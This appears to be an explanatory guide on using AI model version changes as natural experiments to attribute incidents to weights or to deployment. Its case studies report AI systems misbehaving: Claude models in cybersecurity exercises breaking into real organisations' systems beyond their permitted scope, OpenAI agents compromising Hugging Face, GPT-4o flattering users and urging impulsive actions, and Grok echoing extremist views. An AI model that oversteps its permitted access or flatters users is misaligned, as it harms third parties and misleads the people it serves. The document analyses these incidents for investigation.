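# Using AI model version changes as natural experiments to attribute incidents

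## What a change of model version can and cannot show

A model version change is the replacement of one trained AI model by another inside a product that otherwise stays the same. Such changes can help people investigate AI incidents because they sometimes separate the effects of the model from those of the organisation using it. If a shop keeps its staff, rules and software but swaps the model behind its customer-service assistant, and then compensates twice as many customers for bad advice, the new model is an obvious possible cause. Incidents may also fall after a swap, or a company may withdraw a model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The investigator has to work out how much of the change in incidents the model explains, and whether it explains any particular incident.

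### Model, deployment and version

The shop's assistant replies to customers' complaints in a chat window and may give refunds. The model is the trained network that produces the replies. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the provider set during training. The deployment is everything else, including the system prompt (standing instructions that the shop places before every customer's message), the tools that let the model look up an order or pay out money, the filters that block some replies, the settings, the shop's usage policy, and the employee who approves large refunds.

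A model version is one particular set of weights. Providers sell access to versions under names. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version, so its name always refers to the same weights. An alias is a name, often something like "latest", that the provider can point at a new version at any time. If a shop uses an alias, its model can change without any action by the shop.

An incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused or nearly caused harm, though definitions differ on whether to include near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes near misses, while the OECD and the EU's AI Act define incidents by harm that has occurred. The choice of definition can determine what a version comparison finds. If the new model attempts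 far more improper refunds and the approving employee catches every one, the incident count rises sharply if near misses are included but stays at zero otherwise.

### Natural experiments

A randomised trial is the cleanest way to compare two versions. The shop would randomly assign each customer to the old model or the new one, so that the two groups on average differ only in the model, and then compare their incident rates (incidents divided by the amount of use). An investigator who arrives after an incident can rarely do this, because the switch has already happened.

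A change of model version may be a natural experiment. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines a natural experiment as an event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into exposed and unexposed groups, or into groups with different degrees of exposure. So a shop manager who chooses the date of the switch still creates a natural experiment for an outside researcher. The paper's example is the minimum price per unit of alcohol that the Scottish government introduced in 2018. Evaluators compared trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in Scotland, before and after its introduction, with trends in England, which had no such policy.

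A simple before-and-after comparison has no comparison group like England. Someone who looked only at Scottish deaths would attribute the effects of anything else that changed over the same years to the minimum price. The shop has the same problem if it changes models in late November, when Christmas orders bring in more customers with more urgent complaints. The provider's customers who are still on the old version could serve as a comparison group.

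Some writers reserve the term "natural experiment" for changes that sort people as if at random. Craig and colleagues reply that "as-if randomisation" is hard to define precisely and marks one end of a spectrum of usable cases. De Vocht, Katikireddi and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health*, also found the literature ambiguous about where natural experiments end and other observational designs begin. For version changes, the label matters less than how people came to use the new model. *Natural Experiments*, an overview of the methods that public health researchers use, identifies selective exposure as a key difficulty because exposed and unexposed people may differ in ways that affect the outcome. For example, a provider may give the new model to paying customers first, or a shop may switch because it has just had a terrible month. If the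 shop's next month would have been better anyway, the new model wrongly appears to have caused the improvement.

### Two explanations of the same incident

Arguments about version changes usually rest on a wider disagreement about what causes incidents. On one view, the main cause is the model, because training gave it tendencies that would make it misbehave in another company's product too. On the other view, the main cause is deployment, oversight and organisation. Somebody gave an unreliable model broad permissions, poor instructions and little supervision, and another capable model in the same position would have done similar damage.

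Both views are plausible explanations of a set of incidents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In cybersecurity exercises, Claude models had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three such cases after reviewing 141,006 runs, and at the time it considered them closer to operational failures than to model failures. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour. By September, having identified a fourth case, Anthropic had come to see misalignment in the models, in the form of biased reasoning about whether the targets were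 real and a reckless willingness to continue the task. It still held that none of the incidents would have happened in properly isolated environments.

Nobody ever disputed which system had acted. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), which applies criminology to AI incidents, therefore rates confidence that an AI agent performed the actions separately from confidence in the explanation of why. It rates the Anthropic cases "high" for the acts and "medium" for the explanation. Its own theory attributes such behaviour to failures in enforcing constraints during deployment, not to an inherent property of the agent. It also concedes that the technical explanations fit much of the same record, and that its set of incidents contains no cases in which nothing went wrong.

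A change of version helps here because it can move one suspected cause while the other stays put.

| What changes | If the main cause is in the model | If the main cause is in deployment, oversight or organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model | The incident rate shifts with the version | The rate stays about where it was |
| Only the deployment | The rate stays about where it was | The rate shifts with the deployment |

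Anthropic's September tests nearly fill in both rows. For the upper row, the company ran different models through a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. It counted at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs for Claude Mythos 5, 33% for its successor Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. An automated auditor ran the simulation and actively tried to draw out bad behaviour, so conditions were not strictly constant across models. Anthropic hesitates to rely on the exact ranking, but the gap between 82% and 12% is large.

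For the lower row, the company replayed moments from a real incident with the same model, Opus 4.7, and changed only the information the model was given. With that information unchanged, the model acted against the real target in about 69% of replays, mostly by reading pages or user data. The figure fell to about 23% when the researchers inserted a banner saying that access was not permitted. A blunt note from the operator forbidding access brought it to zero.

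Incidents at other companies also suggest that an AI system's behavior depends on more than its model version. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's report, as quoted by the security news outlet CyberScoop, found that the propensity to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the system prompt and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI's summary named both a highly capable internal research model and reduced safeguards as possible causes. A public product can also misbehave without a new model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how a modified system prompt led xAI's chatbot Grok, in May 2025, to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

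So rates move in both rows, which neither explanation allows in its pure form. A little arithmetic on the shop's refunds makes sense of this. Let *a* be the probability that the assistant attempts an improper refund in a given chat, and *b* the probability that the shop's checks let the attempt through. Then:

incident rate = *a* × *b*

Say that *a* is 0.002 under the old version and *b* is 0.5, which gives 10 incidents per 10,000 chats. The new version attempts three times as many improper refunds, so the rate rises to 30. The rate ratio, the new rate divided by the old, is 3. Now suppose that the shop had required a second approval, and that this cut *b* to 0.05. The same swap takes the rate from 1 to 3. The ratio is still 3, but the swap adds 2 incidents per 10,000 chats where before it added 20. If the checks caught everything, the swap would add none, and anyone who counted only completed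 refunds would think the two versions equally safe. (All this assumes that the checks catch both models' attempts equally often. A model that made its improper refunds look more plausible would raise *b* as well.)

A jump in the rate after a version change therefore shows that the new version made a difference in that deployment, but not that the deployment was sound. The shop's checks were lax both before and after the change, and a comparison over time cannot detect the contribution of something that stayed the same. Someone who blames the organisation can accept that the rate tripled and still argue that the real failure was installing a new model without testing it. A flat rate does not rule out a fault in the model either, because two versions from one provider may share a flaw. Anthropic's four incidents involved four different Claude models.

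### Three claims inside "the new model caused it"

People who blame a new version for an incident may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence. They may mean that the incident rate changed when the version did, that the weights caused that change rather than something around them, or that this particular incident would not have happened under the other version.

To show that the incident rate changed with the version, an investigator needs counts of incidents and of use on both sides of the change, a record of which version actually answered, and some reason to think that the rate would otherwise have stayed the same. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) gives a small example of the last requirement. It follows reviewers' scores for an AI agent in production, around the operator's own software releases and around a vendor's launch of a new model on 23 April. The operator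 called its model by a fixed version name, so the launch should have had no effect, and the score index moved by only 0.02, compared with 0.20 at the operator's own release eleven days earlier. The small movement at the launch makes the larger one more believable as a real change, but it does not identify the cause. The release may have taken time to show its full effect, an unrecorded change may have reached production, or the people whom the agent interviewed may have changed, and the operator's change log was not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

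Showing that the new weights caused an incident is harder, because other things usually change along with the model. A provider may release a model with new filters, and a business using it may rewrite its system prompt at the same time. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports give the exact model and system version, and that developers keep change logs covering both the training of each new version and the software around it. With such a log, an investigator can try changing one thing at a time. *CARE* (2026), which deals with customer-service agents, states that "co-occurrence is not causation". Where feasible, its method reruns a failed case while varying the model, the instructions and the tools independently, and it uses the label "unknown" or "multi-cause" when no single cause can be isolated.

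*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) sets a stricter standard. Its researchers alter one part of the environment at a time and blame that part only when harm falls as a result. Where the alteration inserts extra wording, the fall has to be larger than the one that an equally long but neutral note produces, since any additional words might affect how a model behaves. When the model itself is what changes, a sensible counterpart is to run the old version twice and measure how much its results vary.

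The claim about one particular incident is the hardest to support, because the same model can behave differently on the same input. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examines a benchmark in which each model attempted each task three times. In 22.5% of model-task pairs, the model both succeeded and failed at least once. A single failure under the new version is therefore weak evidence that the old one would have done better. A single success can also mislead. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model broke off its attack once it recognised a real company, which looks like good judgement. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the same model backed off only about 5.5% of the time.

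The claim calls for running the recorded inputs of that incident many times on each version. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* does something close to this with 208 harmful sessions. It cuts each session at the first harmful step and has the same model choose that step again five times, first with the context unchanged and then with single edits to it. Substituting a different version at the cut would test the version, but Anthropic notes of its own replays that the substitute model starts partway through actions another model took. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that this kind of counterfactual reasoning tests an attribution without proving it. Converting two incident rates into a probability for one case requires a further calculation with its own assumptions.

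One of these claims can be true while another is false. An overall rate can stay flat while individual incidents depend heavily on the version, if the new model prevents some harms and causes as many others. In the shop whose rate rose from 10 to 30 per 10,000 chats, the new weights may account for the entire rise even if the old model would also have granted a particular customer's improper refund.

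## Recording what changed and when

An investigator who suspects a new model first needs to know what else changed around the same time. Providers' announcements help, but companies write them for users and often publish them late. For example, OpenAI keeps a running list of changes to the models in ChatGPT, called *Model Release Notes*. In an entry dated 4 February 2026, it explained that on 10 January it had reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers, spends reasoning at two of its settings. It had also reduced the time for the "Extended" setting by mistake. For 25 days, people who chose Extended got less reasoning than before under the same model name. Anyone who saw more errors in late January could easily have blamed a change in the model's weights.

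### Building the record

A change record is a dated list of everything that changed in an AI system during the period under investigation.

1. Set the period. Start well before the first incident, because a fault may do no harm until some user meets the conditions that trigger it.
2. Go through the parts of the system one at a time, and give each change its own line even if the company shipped several together. Write "no change" only if somebody checked, and "unknown" otherwise.
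3. Enter the time when each change began to reach users, the time when it had reached all of them, and the time when it ended. Use one time zone throughout.
4. Note who received it: which product, which model, which paying plan, what share of users. (A routing fault can also send people to the wrong version, a problem for the next section.)
5. Keep the old and new wording or value, and say where each came from: the company's logs, its public statement, or a copy that an outsider made.
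6. Enter the dates of the announcement and of any later explanation separately from the date of the change.

The table lists the parts to go through. The filter example is invented, and the others come from OpenAI's notes.

| Part of the system | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exact snapshot before and after | June 2025: OpenAI withdraws an o4-mini snapshot less than a week after deploying it |
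| System prompt | Full text before and after | 22 January 2026: new personality instructions for GPT-5.2 Instant |
| Reasoning settings | The default and the levels on offer | 10 January to 4 February 2026: Extended thinking runs shorter than intended |
| Memory and context handling | How much of earlier messages the model sees | 25 April 2025: OpenAI adjusts when GPT-4o saves memories |
| Filters | Rules and thresholds, including any that feed the incident count | A shop starts to block replies that promise a refund |
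| Tools | What the model can call, and with what permissions | 28 May 2026: OpenAI removes canvas, an editing workspace, from GPT-5.5 Instant |
| Interface | What users see and can choose | September 2025: a control for the level of thinking |
| Usage policy | Who may use the system, and for what | 9 July 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol goes to eligible paid plans only |

Filter changes need especially careful records because filters sometimes produce the incident counts. OpenAI withdrew the o4-mini snapshot after its automated monitoring detected more content flags. If the company had tightened its flagging rules in the same week, flags would have risen even if the model's replies had stayed the same.

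Some announcements do not belong on any of these lines. OpenAI regularly revises its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and most recently listed a revision on 18 August 2026. Publishing a revision does not change a model already in use, so it goes into the record as background until OpenAI links it to a particular update.

### Model only, deployment only, mixed

Once the lines are filled in, the investigator can classify each event. It is **model only** if the weights changed and nothing in the deployment did, **deployment only** if the weights stayed the same, and **mixed** if both changed within the period being compared. Deployment-only events are worth classifying too, because it helps to know how large a shift they produce before blaming a model for a similar shift elsewhere.

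The headings in a provider's log don't reliably show what kind of change was made. OpenAI's notes have an entry called "Improvements to GPT-4o" for 25 April 2025 and one called "Improvement to GPT-4o" for 12 May 2025. In April OpenAI released a new version of the model, while in May it edited the system instructions so that ChatGPT would use its image tool when a user asked for a picture.

The o4-mini snapshot is the closest example in those notes to a model-only change, since OpenAI deployed it, saw a measure worsen and withdrew it. But OpenAI did not say that the prompt and filters had stayed the same, so classifying it as model-only is provisional. The update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 is mixed because OpenAI changed the style of the model's replies and removed canvas at the same time. A writer who found the product worse that week could have been reacting to either change.

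The class also depends on the length of the comparison. If a provider changes the weights on Monday and the prompt on Thursday, daily counts may separate their effects, but monthly counts can't.

### GPT-4o in April 2025: a mixed change

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, reports that it not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began returning users to the earlier version on Monday 28 April.

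OpenAI tunes its models by having them write replies, scoring the replies with a set of reward signals, and adjusting the weights to favour replies that score well. It tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. This update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user ratings can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

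Almost none of this was public at the time. The release note of 25 April mentioned memory, problem-solving in science and mathematics, and a more proactive manner, but not a new reward signal. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, remarked at the launch that there was no official changelog, and OpenAI later conceded that its notes had contained too little information. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI did not give the detail about reward signals until its post of 2 May. An investigator working only from the April note would have known when the model changed but would have had the wrong list of possible causes.

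Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the version, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, the users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but no deployment test measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the version because of the users' reactions, and later called that the wrong decision.

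The A/B test was the kind of randomised comparison that investigators usually lack, but its result was misleading. It measured ratings, preferences between two replies, and patterns of use, all of which flattery tends to improve. A record of what changed should therefore list the outcomes the company measured on the new version before release, because a good result on the wrong outcome is no evidence that the model didn't cause the incident.

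OpenAI also changed the system prompt before it changed the weights back. Late on Sunday 27 April it pushed new instructions to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it started the rollback, which took about 24 hours. The developer Simon Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, published both prompts, which a third party had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the new one told it to avoid flattery. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, had written that the company launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and for a short time the old wording seemed to be the cause. OpenAI then confirmed that it wasn't, and that the new prompt was a stopgap during the rollback. Other observers told Willison that the "vibe" line had been there for much longer.

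So for about a week different people were using different combinations of weights and prompt.

| Dates (2025) | Weights | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Earlier version | Old wording |
| 24 to 25 April | Some users on each version | Old wording |
| 25 to 27 April | April update | Old wording |
| Late 27 April to 28 April | April update | New wording |
| 28 to 29 April | Some users on each version | New wording |
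| After the rollback | Earlier version | OpenAI did not say whether it kept the new wording |

The cleanest comparison here is between the first and third rows, and it supports the view that the new weights mattered. Sycophancy became conspicuous when the update arrived, and OpenAI, which could see internal data, withdrew the update to fix it. The later rows are much less informative because OpenAI said the prompt was meant to mitigate much of the harm but published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the prompt and how much from the rollback.

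The separate effect of each training change in the update also remains unidentified, because OpenAI did not publish results for a version with any single change removed. A later section covers methods for separating the effects of bundled changes. On 10 April, two weeks before the update, OpenAI had also improved ChatGPT's ability to remember things about its users, as TechRadar's *OpenAI just upgraded memory for ChatGPT* (2025) reported. The company said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A comparison of early April with late April would therefore include both changes. ChatGPT was already somewhat sycophantic before the update. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted on release that GPT-4o still "glazes too much" (slang for "flatters too much").

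Outsiders could not settle these points by experiment because they had no version to test once OpenAI had rolled the update back. According to Neowin (2025), the update launched only in ChatGPT and not in the API, which developers use to send requests to a model from their own software. If an investigator suspects a version that is still running, saving its replies to a fixed set of questions takes priority over almost everything else.

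### Claude Code from March to April 2026: three deployment changes

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for having its Claude models write and edit software in a developer's files. For about six weeks in spring 2026, users complained that Claude had got worse, and some suspected Anthropic of weakening the model. Anthropic denied that it ever does so deliberately. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, it traced the problems to three product changes, all of which it had reversed or fixed by 20 April.

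| Change | Start (2026) | End | Who met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| Bug that kept clearing Claude's earlier thinking | 26 March | 10 April | Users of the same models who returned to a session after an hour or more |
| System prompt instruction to be brief | 16 April | 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

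The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it acts. Anthropic lowered the default because at high effort Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had slightly reduced intelligence and greatly reduced waiting. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and a visible selector, but most people stayed on medium, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

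Claude normally keeps its reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for its earlier edits are available at each step. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper, but the bug deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude had less and less record of its reasons as it worked, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The deletions also prevented the caching that makes repeated requests cheap, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits so quickly.

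Exposure to the bug varied a great deal between people. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, mentions having 11 open sessions that he had left for an hour or longer, and estimates that he spends more time in such sessions than in new ones. Someone who starts a new session for every task may never have encountered the bug. Two colleagues using the same model could therefore reach different but accurate conclusions about whether Claude had declined in their own work.

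Not all of Anthropic's staff were using the public build, which made the problem harder to reproduce. An internal experiment with message queues also interfered, and a separate change to how the program displays thinking hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested external builds. Confirming the cause took more than a week. A change record should therefore also list experiments and display changes, along with the exact build each person used when trying to reproduce a fault.

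The brevity instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final replies, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no decline. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the system prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the instruction hurt performance on both models. Anthropic did not name the evaluation or say whether 3% meant percentage points.

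The date makes this change harder to classify, because Anthropic shipped the instruction on 16 April together with a new model, Opus 4.7. The change was deployment only for users who stayed on Opus 4.6 and mixed for those who moved to Opus 4.7 that day. The second group may have seen an even larger difference, because by 23 April the default effort was "xhigh" for Opus 4.7 and high for all other models. A developer who compared her last week on Opus 4.6 with her first days on Opus 4.7 would have been comparing two models under different instructions, and possibly at different effort settings. The record therefore needs a separate class for each group of users.

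Anthropic wrote the instruction because Opus 4.7 was more verbose than its predecessor and the company was tuning Claude Code to suit it, so the decision to release the new model led to the deployment change. The harm from the instruction therefore counts as an effect of the release on users, but not as an effect of the weights. People can argue for a long time about whether "Opus 4.7 caused it" if some mean the release and others mean the weights.

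Anthropic said it could immediately confirm that the API was not affected, but its account included no measurements from the API. Developers who sent requests straight to the API got the same models without Claude Code's defaults, prompt and session handling, so their experience is a natural check on the company's explanation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that neither the API nor the weights had changed, and Willison also concluded that the models were not at fault, but both relied on Anthropic's account.

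None of the three faults was live in the current build between 10 and 16 April. If they explain the complaints, the complaints should have eased that week, except among people who had not yet installed the corrected build. Anthropic did not publish weekly counts, but it said that complaints in early March were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It also said that each change reached different users on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Together, the complaints resembled the gradual failure of one model, which is one reason to include dates and affected groups in every entry of the record.

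### Grok in May and July 2025: changes that outsiders could only partly check

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users' posts on the social network X. xAI attributed both of Grok's best-known failures in 2025 to the deployment. The evidence for that is weaker than in the Claude Code case because xAI disclosed less.

After Grok's unprompted replies in May about an alleged white genocide in South Africa, xAI said in a statement printed by VentureBeat that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 AM PST on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed code review. California was on daylight time in May, so the stated time may be an hour off, which matters to an investigator matching the change to individual posts. VentureBeat noted that xAI gave no names and no technical detail about what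 had changed. Without the old and new text, nobody outside xAI could test whether the edit produced the behaviour.

An episode in February had been easier to check. People on X who could read Grok's prompt found a new line telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and that the company removed it. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, where developers share code and its edit history, and to add a review step and round-the-clock monitoring.

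By July, outsiders had a public record of Grok's prompts, and it led them to a different change from the one xAI eventually blamed. On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. According to PolitiFact, the company added instructions over the holiday weekend to treat subjective views from the media as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI dated the change to Monday 7 July. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), published on the morning of 8 July, reported Hansen's view that the new prompt explained the rightward shift users had noticed. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" the same day.

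xAI gave its own explanation late that Friday, in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, which was already 8 July in most of the world, an update to an upstream code path had added a set of old instructions to what Grok received. They stayed live for 16 hours. xAI said that it had run experiments, removing instructions to see which ones mattered, and had traced the behaviour to three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending the politically correct, and the others told it to reflect the tone of the post and to reply like a human. The effect, according to the company, was that Grok echoed extremist views in the threads it was answering. iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the sentence that bears most on attribution, in which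 xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, later told members of Congress the same thing in a letter that Jewish Insider obtained.

Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending the politically correct appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. This does not refute xAI's account, because instructions that arrived by a separate path would be missing from its repository of official prompts, which xAI also updated by hand. But the public record was incomplete when it was needed, and we have only xAI's word for the text, the start time and the experiments.

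Accounts also differed on whether users had provoked the posts. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre recorded that the historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified", and Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. Unprompted references count against the explanation that Grok merely echoed the posts it was shown. They count less against the claim that bad instructions were the cause, since an instruction can change behaviour in threads where nobody said anything extreme.

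The New York Times ran the most informative outside test, putting 41 political questions to Grok through its API under the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). By 11 July the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third to the left, according to the Times passage that FlowingData (2025) reproduces. A version of Grok sold to businesses without those editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers. The test is good evidence that xAI's prompts could shift Grok's politics within days, but only indirect evidence about what happened on 8 July, because it measured political leaning rather than hate speech and the published prompts omit the instructions that xAI blamed.

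Even if xAI was right about the instructions, two gaps remain in the case for attributing the July incident to deployment changes alone. First, Musk's announcement did not specify what had improved on 4 July, so the update may have included a new version of the model. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers asked the company what tests it had run before the updates of 14 May and 4 July, and whether those tests had given any warning. Second, xAI found that the behaviour stopped when it removed three lines of the instructions, which shows that those lines were necessary with that model. It does not show whether another model would have praised Hitler on the same instructions.

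A successful prompt fix does not prove that the prompt was the cause, either. Later in July, xAI found that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. The company edited the prompt to stop this, but also wrote that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works" (The Decoder, 2025). In April, OpenAI had likewise used new instructions to limit a fault that came from training. The record should therefore list a fix as a separate change and leave the cause open.

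The Grok 4 fix is easy to record because the edits in xAI's repository are public and dated. Willison (2025) linked to these commits and quoted the line that tells Grok to answer from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. An investigator can copy the exact wording into the record and run the same question with and without that line. For the 7 July change, they can record only what xAI said.

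## Finding out which version answered the user

A change record gives the date a provider released a version, but a request sent after that date may still have gone to a different version. To interpret a shift in incidents, an investigator needs the exposure share, the fraction of requests that the new version answered. To explain a single incident, they need to know which version wrote the reply.

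### Why another version may have answered

Aliases are designed to be pointed at new models, but a name that looks fixed can be redirected too. On 29 January 2026 Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found the entry in Together's changelog after their own monitoring had detected a change. A company whose software requested the old name would have switched models without changing its code.

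New versions also take time to reach people. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 took two days to reach everyone, and some users don't adopt a new model even when they can. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed developers who had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 before a 19-day government suspension. In the two weeks after access returned, 26.9% of the code changes that Claude Code helped them propose named Fable 5. Assuming that they used Fable 5 for everything from the day it returned would misattribute nearly three-quarters of that work.

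Some products choose a model for each message. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. The next month it began sending many of them to GPT-5 Instant instead. If a distressed user of GPT-4o received a harmful reply that autumn, the model name displayed in ChatGPT was therefore poor evidence of which model wrote it.

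Anthropic similarly switches to an Opus model when its safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and replies, block a message. Anthropic says the classifiers check every request to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and that users working on offensive cybersecurity or much of biology should expect Opus models to answer often. Hua, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that one in five Fable 5 runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of hard command-line tasks, fell back to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal.

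The replacement model has also changed. Anthropic's developer guide described fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, while its later account of the biology safeguards describes re-routing blocked requests to Opus 5. Two biologists who both "used Fable 5", one in June and one in late August, may have read answers from different Opus models. Anthropic's apps switch models automatically by default, but if a user turns this setting off, the conversation pauses instead.

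This kind of fallback leaves a trace. When a developer turns on automatic retries in the API, Anthropic marks the response to show what happened. Without automatic retries, a blocked request comes back labelled as a refusal, with a field that identifies the classifier. A company that keeps whole responses, not just the text shown to the customer, can check months later which model answered. Attribution is harder when neither the user nor the provider knows that something unusual answered.

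### Anthropic's misrouted requests in August 2025

Anthropic sells access to Claude through its own API and two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It runs the models on three kinds of chip, each needing its own software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in this infrastructure that overlapped in August and September 2025, while users complained that Claude had got worse.

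The largest fault was in routing. Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Sonnet 4's service that could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. On 5 August, some ordinary, short requests began going to those servers and got worse answers. The fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread traffic between servers unintentionally sent more short requests to them, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix on its own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September, and on Bedrock by 18 September.

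About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. This is compatible with the 0.8% figure because people send many messages. If each message had carried an independent 0.8% risk, someone who sent 45 would have had a 30% chance of at least one bad routing. The risks weren't independent, though, because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning that a server that has answered a request will probably answer the follow-ups too. Poor answers therefore tended to cluster in some people's sessions, as they did with the Claude Code bug of 2026.

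Misrouted traffic reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour on Anthropic's own API, but it peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. If Anthropic had damaged the model's weights, the fault should have appeared on every platform that ran them. A fault that is common on one platform and almost absent on another points to the way the company serves the model.

The other two faults fit the same pattern. On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured the servers that run its own API on Google's TPU chips, and Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. This affected three different models, Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, at the same time, but did not affect the cloud services. The third fault came from a bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code for TPUs, which sometimes made the system drop the most probable next token.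 Anthropic confirmed it on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Opus 3, again only on its own platform.

Anthropic published the share of misrouted requests on each platform but not the number of complaints, so outsiders can't check whether Bedrock customers complained less. It blamed infrastructure alone, but didn't say whether the million-token servers held exactly the same weights as the ordinary ones. A difference between platforms can also come from the weights, if a provider updates one platform first. OpenAI put its sycophantic GPT-4o update into ChatGPT but not the API, so the two differed that week because ChatGPT had a new model. Comparing platforms works only after someone has established that they were meant to be running the same version.

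For weeks, Anthropic's own tests missed the problem users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because it depended on how many requests the server was processing together and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so one good rerun doesn't rule out such a fault.

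### How partial exposure hides an effect

A small exposure share also makes an effect hard to see in the incident rate. Suppose that *r* is the incident rate under the old version and RR is the true rate ratio, so the new version's rate is RR × *r*. If the new version answers a fraction *e* of requests and the old version answers the rest, the overall rate is:

observed rate = (1 − *e*) × *r* + *e* × RR × *r*

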